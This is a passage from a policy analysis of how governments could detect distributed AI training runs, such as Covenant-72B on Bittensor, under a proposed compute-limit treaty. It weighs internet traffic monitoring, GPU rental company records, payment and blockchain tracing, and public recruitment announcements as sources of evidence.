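| Covenant-72B | about 12.5 Mb/s | about 200 Mb/s |
| INTELLECT-2, answer-producing nodes | very little | up to about 280 Mb/s |

These figures are weaker evidence against Rahman than they look, because Rahman's figure is about developers who are hiding. The table shows what a monitor might find when developers have no reason to save bandwidth beyond what their connections require. Much of Covenant-72B's download came from each node fetching about 16 updates separately, and a design that combined them first would need to download far less.

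The comparison with household connections is more doubtful. Rahman compares a node's steady traffic with the maximum speed of a typical line, but households rarely use close to that much. A node running at 40 Mb/s around the clock would move 432 GB a day, while four hours of video at 5 Mb/s comes to 9 GB. The node would therefore stand out on a residential street by volume alone, even if its traffic had no pattern. It would be much less conspicuous in an office building or a commercial data centre, where half a million dollars' worth of chips is more likely to be installed.

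Using less bandwidth also costs money. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $31 million if each site has 100 Mb/s, and $34 million on an average Chinese connection, which uploads at 47 Mb/s. At 30 Mb/s it costs $119 million, and at 10 Mb/s $2.8 billion. So 40 Mb/s is close to the point where cutting bandwidth further becomes expensive. If monitoring could reliably detect connections using about that much, it would make evasion much more expensive, even without catching everyone.

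Rahman's rating is hard to dispute for state-backed runs, because the network operators who hold the records answer to the government that protects the run. For private groups, whether the rating holds depends on how monitors would use the records. Using traffic monitoring to search a whole country has a problem that even a very good detector would not solve.

### Why a good detector would still raise mostly false alarms

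Suppose a country has 100 million internet lines, and 1,000 of them serve nodes in training runs. The base rate, meaning the share of lines that really belong to a run, is then one in 100,000. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the nodes and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other lines. Each search would produce:

- true alerts: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false alerts: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alert in a hundred would be correct. At an hour per alert, one investigator would need about 50 working years to check the results of a single search. Catching every node instead of 99% would add just ten true alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one line in 100,000.

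These invented inputs favour the detector. No published classifier has shown error rates that low for this task, and 1,000 nodes is a lot. With the roughly 24 nodes that submitted updates in an average Covenant-72B round, the detector would still raise 100,000 false alerts to find 24 real ones. Rahman's simulator suggests that a handful of sites could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Watching for longer removes random false alarms, but not those from lines whose normal traffic resembles training. If all false alarms were random, a line would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly flagged in two separate weeks, which would leave about 100 false alerts against 980 true ones. In practice, they are unlikely to be random. A company that copies its data to another office every half hour will look like a node in both weeks.

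### A lead changes the sum

If investigators start from a known lead, such as one node or storage address, they can examine only the lines that connected to it. This makes the pool smaller and raises the share of real nodes in it. The table compares a national search with two searches that start from a lead, again using invented pool sizes.

| Lines examined | Nodes among them | Nodes flagged | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts |
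|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million, the whole country | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | about 100,000 |
| 10,000 that used a known storage address | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 9 |
| The same 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 |
| 200 that exchanged a lot of data with a known node | 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9 |

With the lead, about two-thirds of the alerts are correct even from the worse detector, which raises false alarms 50 times as often as the better one. Across the whole country, that detector would produce about five million false alerts. Timing is also far more informative in a small pool. Many lines in a country of 100 million will be busy at the same moments as a known node by chance, but few of 200 lines will keep matching it for weeks unless they have something to do with it.

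How far investigators can get from one node depends on how the run moves its data. If they found a Covenant-72B node and checked only its access provider's records, they would find Cloudflare addresses that many other customers may share. To get further, they would need Cloudflare to identify the account and list everyone who had read its files, and that single request could expose most of the run. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, one node leads to its neighbours, and investigators would have to ask each neighbour's access provider in turn, possibly in several countries. In both cases, the companies must still have the records when investigators ask for them.

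Rahman similarly notes that physically searching even one site can yield evidence about the rest of the network. Traffic records seem much more useful for tracing the rest of a network once one site is known than for finding that first site. That usually takes another source, such as an informant, a payment or the company that rented out the chips.

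## What can companies that rent out GPUs see?

A company that rents out GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models, can see a node's chips and traffic, and it knows who pays for the chips. It can therefore provide better evidence than a network operator can, if the run uses rented machines and the company keeps and shares its records.

### What the nodes have been

Covenant AI expected each participant in Covenant-72B to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and Lidin and colleagues report that some brought more. Nvidia (2026) sells eight B200s as a single server with 1,440 GB of memory. The server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, about as much as 11 households by Kryś and colleagues' conversion, so few people would run one at home.

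To compare this server with MIRI's registration threshold, its speed has to be converted into H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 15,824 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia gives the server's speed as 36,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers:

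36,000 × 8 = 288,000 TPP, and 288,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents

The 4-bit speed on Nvidia's product page gives the same result. One such server therefore exceeds both the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and the proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB, though by less than 15%. Every Covenant-72B node would have needed registration even if counted alone. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each, half the limit, so they would have needed registration only because the treaty also counts chips that work together over a network.

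Nobody seems to have published how much of the hardware in open runs was rented. Macrocosmos rented the machines for Orion-100B, but Lidin and colleagues don't say where Covenant-72B's participants got theirs. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round, and the rewards encouraged newcomers to step in quickly when others left. This pattern hints at renting, because renting a server for a few weeks suits it better than buying one for about half a million dollars. But companies using their own idle servers could have produced the same pattern.

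### What a rental company records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what cloud companies already record, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others. Customers have to request a type and number of machines for a set time, so the company knows the chip hours and the memory. To look after its equipment, it also records traffic between machines, data entering and leaving the data centre, and energy use. Some companies record how busy the chips and their memory are. Customer records include names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and times of access.

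Companies that rent out GPUs don't normally collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy. Heim and his co-authors think chips could eventually confirm facts about a job without revealing its contents, but estimate that building this into the hardware would take two to four years.

If a Covenant-72B node ran on a rented server, these records would show the GPUs stopping for each exchange of updates, so the rental company could rule out most backups as the cause of the traffic. An internet access provider would see only the transfers.

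The rental company also has far fewer customers to search. Suppose 10,000 servers are on long rentals and 24 of them belong to a training run. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms, compared with 100,000 in the national search described earlier. These numbers are invented, and no rental company appears to have published a test of such a detector.

If one customer splits a run across several accounts, the rental company can look for shared billing details, devices or IP addresses. If the accounts belong to different people, it can look for servers that pause at the same moments and send data to the same place. If the run is split across several rental companies, somebody has to combine their records. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and IP addresses might reveal a split run, but that this will be hard unless the companies share information.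 Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government could set up such sharing.

### Can a split run be put back together?

Seferis and Fist call the practice of splitting or disguising a job to avoid regulation **compute structuring**. The name comes from finance, where people break up a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report. A developer might run smaller jobs one after another, run them side by side while they exchange updates, or make training look like some other kind of work. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting all of these is probably feasible, on five assumptions:

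- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record the measurements described above while protecting customers' privacy.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist say this happens only partially today.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months. A method that forces them to take three years or more therefore counts as a success.

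The method first classifies each job. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, the company compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training".

The company then adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed the legal threshold, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

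Seferis and Fist argue that developers can't defeat this method by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. They also argue that side-by-side jobs would be detectable because they would exchange data at regular intervals, even if they exchanged 1,000 times less than usual. The method would fail only if the jobs needed to exchange almost nothing, for example if developers could train parts of a model independently and combine them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works for frontier models.

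Seferis and Fist make these arguments without running any experiments, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

### Applying the method to Covenant-72B

The method was designed for a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs at 10²⁴. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ in total, so the whole run would have fallen below that flag even as a single job. One node running at full rated speed for three months would have reached only about 1.4 × 10²³. The speed threshold, set so that a frontier model would take three to four years to train at that speed, is roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s, far more than one node's 18. Each node was typically one server, so there were usually no fast links between machines to measure. Unless the customer declared it as training, the method would probably have classified a typical node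 as "non-training" and never compared it with the others.

Lower thresholds would fix this. For MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same reasoning gives a flag at 10²² FLOP and a speed threshold of about 8 to 11 H100s. A Covenant-72B node would exceed both, but so would many ordinary customers, since a single server with eight H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. That reasoning doesn't apply to runs costing about a million dollars, and neither does the assumption of fewer than ten cloud companies.

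The data test needs changing too. Covenant-72B's nodes uploaded about 4,400 times less than if they had sent a full update after every step, a bigger cut than the 1,000-fold one Seferis and Fist considered. A node that stayed throughout still moved many terabytes, so their broader point holds. However, their test measures what jobs send each other, and Covenant-72B's nodes sent everything through Cloudflare. Rental companies would instead have to compare the places their customers' machines connect to.

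The larger gap is that the method starts from one customer. It can detect a developer who opens several accounts, as long as the identity checks work, but Covenant-72B's participants were separate people. Finding them would require comparing customers with one another.

If one rental company refuses to share its records, the others can still notice that a job looks like training and keeps exchanging data with outside computers, which Seferis and Fist consider suspicious in itself. But they can't calculate the run's total compute. If a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP had half its nodes at companies that don't report, the visible half would be 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, below MIRI's limit.

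Rental companies might also be dishonest. Singapore-based Megaspeed rents out computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese firms, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and the case was still open in November 2026. The investigation had a named suspect and included on-site inspections.

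### Customer-identification rules in late 2026

US rules still don't require rental companies to report training jobs in the way Seferis and Fist assume. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement in January 2024. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that the proposal would have required US companies renting out computing to identify foreign customers and report foreign transactions that could lead to a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

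The records required by the Department of Commerce's proposed "know your customer" rule would have included card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the time of each access, according to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, which objected to the rule on privacy grounds. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

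A draft bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it doesn't appear to have become law. The House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It would let the Commerce Department control the renting of advanced chips abroad, but it was still pending in early December (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

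Without waiting for it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

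Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another listed country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the threshold can apply across "linked data centers" and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

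Regulators expect suppliers to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, and the supplier goes ahead without resolving the matter, regulators presume the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve these companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

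The rule gives rental companies abroad a strong reason to learn who their customers are, but its threshold is far too high for internet training:

| Computing | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's registration threshold | about 253,000 | 16 |
| One Covenant-72B node with eight B200s | 288,000 | about 18 |
| The 24.4 nodes submitting updates in an average round, at eight B200s each | about 7 million | about 440 |
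| US remote-access threshold | 12 million | about 760 |

A Chinese company could therefore rent as much computing as all these nodes combined without crossing the US threshold. At full rated speed, 760 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule also depends on who owns the customer, so a group with no link to a listed country could rent more than that without triggering it.

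Chip sellers and governments outside the United States are also putting pressure on rental companies. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both measures would help show where the chips are, but neither would identify a training run.

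### GPU marketplaces

Some rentals go through online marketplaces, where many owners list their machines and customers rent them for short periods. The 2024 proposal would have covered at least some of these rentals because, as DWT explains, it applied to any US person offering computing on which customers can run their own software, including machines dedicated to a single customer. A US marketplace that rents machines to customers in its own name would probably have been covered. If the marketplace only introduced customers to owners, the duty might have fallen on the owners, some of whom may have a single machine. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of a US company's service, but a foreign owner who lists a machine on a US marketplace is a supplier, not a reseller.

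The November rule fits marketplaces poorly because it applies to whoever possesses the chips, and small owners will rarely come near 12 million TPP. Their machines would be counted together only if they were "linked data centers", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as facilities connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. It is unclear whether that covers unrelated owners who use the same website. Even for ordinary data centres, the firm finds it unclear whether operators must add up the access they give to separate restricted customers.

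When a GPU is rented through a marketplace, the marketplace would normally know who rented which machine and for how long, while the machine's owner or the owner's internet provider is better placed to measure traffic and power.

In open runs, the person who rents a server may be only a participant, so a customer check would identify the participant and not the developer. The November rule partly addresses this because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it also covers customers who are "participating in the training" of models for a restricted company. In principle, that includes someone who rents a server to join such a company's internet run, but the 12 million TPP threshold still applies.

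### What would remain outside

If every rental company checked its customers, kept these measurements and shared them, a group without its own chips would find it hard to train a model above MIRI's limit unnoticed. It would have to buy chips instead, which costs much more for a single run than the roughly $1 million needed to rent them. Finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take at least 117 H100s, which would cost about $3.7 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. At the speeds chips reach in practice, it would take considerably more chips and money. The buyer could resell the chips afterwards, but would have to house and power them, and the purchase might also leave a record.

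These checks would miss organisations that already own chips. Any company, university or public body with a few dozen servers could do a run near 10²⁴ FLOP, and there are far more of these than the dozen or so companies that could train a frontier model. Groups of smaller owners could also pool their machines, as participants in open runs already do.

Rental companies in countries that don't cooperate would also still be gaps, as would state-backed runs on government hardware. The November rule covers some of these companies because they need US chips, but it can't make a government report its own run. Nobody knows what share of past runs used rented machines, so it's unclear how many of them full coverage of rentals would have caught.

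## What do payments reveal?

A server like those Covenant-72B's participants used costs about half a million dollars, and few owners would lend one to strangers for three months without being paid. Those payments leave records. Some open runs pay through a public blockchain, which anyone can read without a warrant or a company's help. For other runs, banks, chip sellers and rental companies hold the records. The blockchain shows every payment but seldom a name, while bank records include names but don't show what the machines were doing.

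### How Subnet 3 paid its contributors

Bittensor divides its network into subnets, each of which rewards one kind of work with tokens. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Subnet 3, also called Templar, and paid contributors through a scheme called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

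A participant first creates two cryptographic keys. The coldkey controls the money and should stay off the training machine, and the hotkey identifies the node. According to Bittensor's *Mining*, a guide for participants, the participant pays a non-refundable fee from the coldkey, and the network gives the hotkey a numbered slot on the subnet. The fee rises by 26% with each new registration and then halves about every 72 minutes. By default it can range from 0.0005 to 100 TAO, Bittensor's main token, or from 17 cents to $33,800 at the early April 2026 price of about $338 per TAO.

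A subnet has 256 slots by default. Once they are full, each newcomer replaces the participant who earns least. New arrivals are normally protected from replacement for about 14 hours, though the subnet's owner can change this period. Newcomers don't have to identify themselves, and in the 2025 test anyone with an internet connection could join without "approval, coordination, or identification".

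The node then trains, and uploads its updates to its own cloud storage. In the 2025 test, it also posted the keys for reading that storage to the blockchain so that other participants could fetch its updates.

A validator scores the updates. Validators are participants who have put up tokens as a stake, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly. To test an update, the validator applies a scaled-down version of it to the current model and measures the change in prediction error on a sample of text:

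**score = error before the update − error after the update**

These scores vary widely from round to round, and the validators in the 2025 test could compare only five nodes per round. They therefore converted the results into a running rating, similar to a chess rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses.

The validator also has to catch nodes that copy another node's update. Each node receives its own portion of the training text, and an honest update should reduce the error more on that portion than on random text. A copied update usually shows no such difference, so the node's score moves towards zero. Other checks, which take less compute, detect updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and nodes whose copy of the model is out of sync. Each failure cuts the node's score by a quarter.

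The validator turns scores into pay by subtracting the lowest score from each node's score, squaring the result and dividing by the sum of the squares. Three nodes that are 3, 2 and 1 points above the lowest would have squares of 9, 4 and 1 and receive 64%, 29% and 7% of the reward. Squaring encourages someone with ten chips to run one strong node instead of ten weak ones. The validator posts the shares to the blockchain. Bittensor's software combines the shares from different validators and credits new tokens to the hotkeys, by default about every 72 minutes.

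Covenant AI therefore didn't have to pay its contributors itself. An investigator with access to all the company's bank accounts might have found no payments to the people who trained its model, although the blockchain listed them all.

### What anyone could read

Bittensor publishes the state of each subnet as a data structure called the metagraph. Anyone can look at it without taking part, as Bittensor's *Understanding Neurons* points out. Bittensor's *Subnet Metagraph* lists the contents, which for each participant include:

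- the hotkey and the coldkey
- the block in which the participant registered, which gives the date
- current earnings and performance scores
- the IP address and port of the participant's server, if it has published them
- a name, if the owner has chosen to give one

For a monitor, this is close to a staff list with start dates and wages. The monitor can also look up past records, because the metagraph describes the subnet at any given block and the network adds a block every 12 seconds. Outsiders have already used these data on a large scale. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) assembled nearly two years of stakes, rewards and performance scores for all active subnets to measure how concentrated the network's wealth was.

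The same study found that a participant's stake strongly predicted its earnings, while the network rewarded performance only weakly. A monitor therefore shouldn't treat a key's earnings as a measure of its computing. The finding covers the whole network, but a subnet using Gauntlet may tie pay to work more closely.

The storage keys in the 2025 test could be more useful to an investigator than the earnings. In the earlier example of traffic monitoring, knowing a storage address narrowed the search considerably, and in this test the blockchain supplied the keys to read every node's storage. Anyone who used them could have seen when each update arrived and how large it was. Covenant-72B's participants also had read access to one another's storage.

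### Why "at least 70 participants" is a lower bound

Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain to count at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B's training run. They counted each numbered slot whose updates went into the model at some point during the run. A slot can change owners, for example when a newcomer displaces the lowest earner. Successive owners count as one participant, so the true number could be higher.

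The argument works only if nobody held more than one slot. According to the 2025 paper, registering several times and submitting identical updates is a known problem, and Gauntlet is designed to make it unprofitable. But one company could still have run several honest nodes on separate servers, and a participant who lost a slot and later registered again could appear under two numbers. The count of seventy slots is therefore reliable, but it is only a rough guide to how many people took part.

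The metagraph lists both hotkeys and coldkeys. One coldkey can control several hotkeys, so counting coldkeys would probably come closer to the number of owners, though it would still count a person with two coldkeys twice.

The record is an even poorer guide to how much computing was done. Even the developers could only estimate that participants in the 2025 test had processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, because each node chose how much text to use. By the usual rule of thumb, that is 7 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures are far below the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, but for a run near a legal limit, a factor of two could determine whether the run was illegal.

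### Other projects put less on the record

Nous Research, a start-up that trains open models, uses a different blockchain, Solana, for its Psyche network. Its paper *Democratizing AI* describes a design in which a program on the blockchain coordinates each run. The program stores the run's details and the list of participants, sets when each phase starts, and receives reports from nodes that check on one another. After each stretch of training, it can also receive a link to the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. An outsider could use these entries to follow a run's progress and might find the model.

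The description covers participation but not wages, so a monitor who looked only for payments could miss such a run. It doesn't list network addresses either. Psyche's nodes find each other by cryptographic key, and Nous Research says that about 90% of connections are direct, with relays carrying the rest. Machines that connect directly learn each other's addresses, so a participant could see more than someone who only reads the blockchain. The reverse was true in Covenant-72B, because its nodes didn't need direct connections.

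Lidin and colleagues note that Psyche's first run, like Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, accepted only participants approved by the organisers. The organisers of such runs know who took part, and an investigator can ask them. Covenant AI, which did not require approval, may know little more about its participants than anyone can read on the blockchain.

### From a key to a person

A key is a long number that its owner generates on a computer without having to give a name. *Bittensor Protocol* quotes the claim in Bittensor's white paper that participants can work "globally and anonymously".

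The blockchain doesn't reliably show where a node is either. A node that serves requests from validators publishes its IP address, but Gauntlet's nodes exchange everything through cloud storage and have no obvious need to publish theirs. An address that does appear may belong to a rented server, in which case it leads to the rental company. The blockchain also doesn't list a node's hardware, because Gauntlet scores the node's update without inspecting the machine.

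Analysts get further by linking keys to one another. Bittensor gives them some links for free:

- A coldkey shows which hotkeys belong together.
- A hotkey can hold slots on several subnets at once, which connects a node's training work to whatever else its owner does there.
- Participants may publish the same IP address. Bittensor's own documentation includes a short program that lists participants who share one.

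Other links are guesses based on payments. If one wallet pays the registration fees of five apparently unrelated nodes, or five nodes send their earnings to the same wallet, the same person or company probably runs all five. Bitcoin analysts have another clue, because one payment can draw on several addresses, and whoever makes it normally controls all of them. Bittensor lacks this clue because it keeps a running balance for each account.

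These guesses miss links when an owner keeps separate wallets that never transact with each other. They also create false links when many people use one wallet, such as the customers of a company that holds tokens for them. False links are worse for innocent people, because an investigator may treat a stranger's wallet as part of a training run.

The link between a payment address and a person's name usually comes from an exchange, a company that swaps tokens for ordinary money. A participant who has to pay a rental company or an electricity bill in dollars will probably use one. Exchanges generally give each customer a separate deposit address, and those that follow anti-money-laundering rules check the customer's identity documents. If a node's earnings arrive at such an address, the exchange can match them to a customer. The exchange's customer records aren't public, so an investigator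 needs to make a legal request, and the exchange has to be in a country that will honour it.

Each step in tracing a payment to a person adds some doubt. Suppose an analyst links a node's coldkey to a second wallet, links that wallet to an exchange account, and then assumes that the account holder runs the server. If each step is right nine times in ten (an invented but fairly generous figure), the whole chain is right about 73% of the time. That is enough to justify investigating the account holder, but not to prove that they took part. The last step may be the least reliable, since the account holder could be the operator's accountant, investor or relative.

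### Covenant AI leaves in public

In April 2026, a dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor tested how much outsiders can learn from these records. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block, Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised network. He said Steeves had cut off token rewards to Covenant AI's subnets and sold tokens in large, visible amounts to pressure the company. Dare and Steeves were both co-authors on the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

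Steeves denied it the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he couldn't suspend anyone's rewards and had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he sold because the three subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all of their rewards. In response to the complaint that his sales were visible, he said this was "impossible to avoid in my position".

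TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) says that community members found a wallet within hours of the announcement and attributed it to Dare. The wallet had received 34,700 TAO and 2,506 TAO in two transfers, which TAO Daily describes as roughly $10 million in proceeds from selling the three subnets' tokens.

The amateurs worked quickly but didn't settle the matter. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* noted that nobody had independently verified the claim that Dare had sold the tokens, and that he hadn't responded to it publicly. CryptoSlate put the sale before the announcement, while TAO Daily put it afterwards. The order matters because selling first would have meant selling at the higher price. The blockchain records the time of every transfer, so anyone could check the order if the wallet was Dare's. The amounts and times were therefore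 never much in doubt, but people could still dispute who owned the wallet and why the owner sold.

Payments can show when a run stops, which could help in monitoring a pause. If Steeves is right that the subnets were burning nearly all of their rewards, a monitor could have seen from the blockchain that contributors were no longer earning, without any announcement from Covenant AI.

The second is that a team can take its next run elsewhere. Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work on distributed training outside Bittensor. The old records, including the keys that took part in Covenant-72B, stay public, and investigators could still use them to look for the same people. But if the team paid for a new run by bank transfer, or on a blockchain that nobody was watching, those payments wouldn't add to the records. Investigators who monitored only one blockchain would lose track of the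 developer and have to find it again.

Bittensor still hosts other training projects. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release about a September conference, reports that a team called Chutes announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The dispute also bears on whether anyone could cut off the payments. According to The Block, three people jointly control upgrades to Bittensor's software. Dare claims that Steeves in practice controls all three, which Steeves hadn't addressed by 10 April. If Dare is right, a government could press a single person to change how the network pays. But there may be nobody to order if the network is as decentralised as advertised, and a government could then use the public record to watch a run but not to stop it.

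### Ordinary money

Developers of private runs have no reason to use a public blockchain. They pay for chips, rented servers, electricity and staff like any other business, and the records include the names of both parties. A rental invoice also gives the type of machine and the rental period. A bank sees only the payer, recipient, amount and date. It can guess from a payment to a GPU rental company that the customer needed computing, but it can't tell whether the customer was training a language model or rendering a film.

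Rahman expects financial and procurement records to be very effective at detecting distributed training, because private purchases on the scale required are "easily detectable" in a market economy. He compares distributed training to structuring in finance, which enforcement agencies already detect. He doesn't test the claim, which concerns purchases of millions to billions of dollars.

The comparison is only partly convincing. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone who repeatedly deposits $9,500 stands out because one bank sees a pattern of deposits that few honest customers would make. Payments for a split training run could come from different people, through different banks, to different rental companies, so no bank would see all of them, and each would be an ordinary business expense.

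Payments might still reveal such a run if the developer reimburses the participants. One account would then send regular payments to a couple of dozen recipients, most of whom pay for GPUs, and someone who can see all of the accounts could spot this. Many software companies with contractors would probably produce a similar pattern, so it is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a run.

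### How much spending stands out

Some rough figures show where a run might become conspicuous. The lowest is Chutes's self-reported $6,500 for a run on RTX 5090 graphics cards. The press release doesn't say how much text the team used, so the cost can't be converted to FLOP. But spending that small could not stand out in any financial system.

The rental cost of a run at MIRI's limit is about $1 million. If 24 participants split this cost, each would spend about $42,000, or $14,000 a month over three months. About that many participants submitted updates in an average Covenant-72B round. Spending $14,000 a month would be ordinary for a technology company but very unusual for a student.

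| Spending | What it buys | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | Chutes' run, by its own account | probably nobody |
| about $42,000 | one of 24 equal shares in a rented run of 10²⁴ FLOP | the rental company, if it checks its customers |
| about $500,000 | 16 H100s, MIRI's registration threshold | the chip seller |
| about $3.7 million | 117 H100s, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at full speed | the chip seller, the buyer's bank and its auditors |

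Even the largest purchase in the table, 117 H100s, is only about one part in 134,000 of the world's chip stock in late 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI. The size of a purchase matters less than whether it fits the buyer. A company that already sells AI services would attract no attention by buying 117 H100s. A firm with four employees and no obvious use for the chips might, if the seller asked questions.

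If governments paused most large training runs, fewer companies would have a legitimate reason to buy dozens of AI chips at once, and each remaining purchase would be easier to check. But running existing models would still require many chips, so legitimate purchases would continue. Financial records would also miss chips that the developer bought before the pause, and a state-backed run could draw on budgets that no outside bank or auditor sees.

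### Volunteers who are not paid

A run that pays nobody leaves no transfers between its developer and its participants. Folding@home is a precedent for relying on volunteers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared Bittensor's approach to "a modern version of folding@home", according to TAO Daily, but Bittensor's contributors received tokens that they could sell for millions of dollars, and Folding@home's volunteers did not.

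Unpaid participants still have costs. A server like those in Covenant-72B would use about 31,000 kilowatt-hours over 90 days at full load. That would show up clearly on a home electricity bill, but it might not at a university or an office with its own server room. The institution would also probably have bought the server for another purpose, perhaps years earlier. Financial records are therefore most likely to reveal a run that recruits strangers and pays them on a public blockchain, and least likely to reveal one among friends who already own their chips.

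## What do open recruitment and public dashboards reveal?

Developers who want strangers to contribute machines to a training run have to announce the run, the hardware it needs and how to join, and outsiders can read the same announcements. For open runs, outsiders have been able to learn the planned size of a run this way months before it finished. Some developers also publish a live view of the machines taking part. But developers disclose this information by choice, and a ban would remove most of their reasons to do so.

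### What a call for contributors gives away

According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from autumn 2025, training of Covenant-72B began on 12 September and anyone in the world could join without approval, though participants needed at least eight B200 chips or the equivalent to be competitive. The company also gave the model's size, the dataset, the number of participants (more than 20) and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb turns these figures into a forecast:

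6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.2 trillion tokens ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The forecast was about 8% above the final total, so a monitor could have known the run's approximate size months before Covenant AI announced the finished model.

These details were easy to find. *Covenant72B Marks a Breakthrough in Decentralized AI Training*, on the Bittensor news site The Tao Daily, links to the project's website, code, newsletter, X account and chat server. The Tao Daily's *Covenant AI Updates Community Live from NeurIPS Conference* summarises the 17th episode of Covenant AI's regular public broadcast, in which the team described the run's progress during training.

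Recruitment can start well before training. By June 2025, Build Club's *Powering the future* was advertising an event for people who might lend GPUs to Pluralis, about three months before the start-up's first public run. The README for *node0*, the software for that run, lists a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory as the minimum. Far more people own such a card than a server costing half a million dollars, and the developer has to advertise widely to reach them.

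### Plans are often larger than runs

Prime Intellect chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1, so outsiders couldn't join the run to observe it. They still knew about it almost from the start. The newsletter Import AI covered the announcement in early October 2024 and the finished model about two months later. It also pointed readers to a live dashboard for a 15-billion-parameter model that Nous Research was training at the time.

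Nous Research approved the participants in the first run on Psyche too, but it publicly announced the model's size, its datasets and a target of 20 trillion tokens, released the code, and set up a web page with real-time statistics. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times MIRI's limit. The version that Lidin and colleagues later tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the target, which comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

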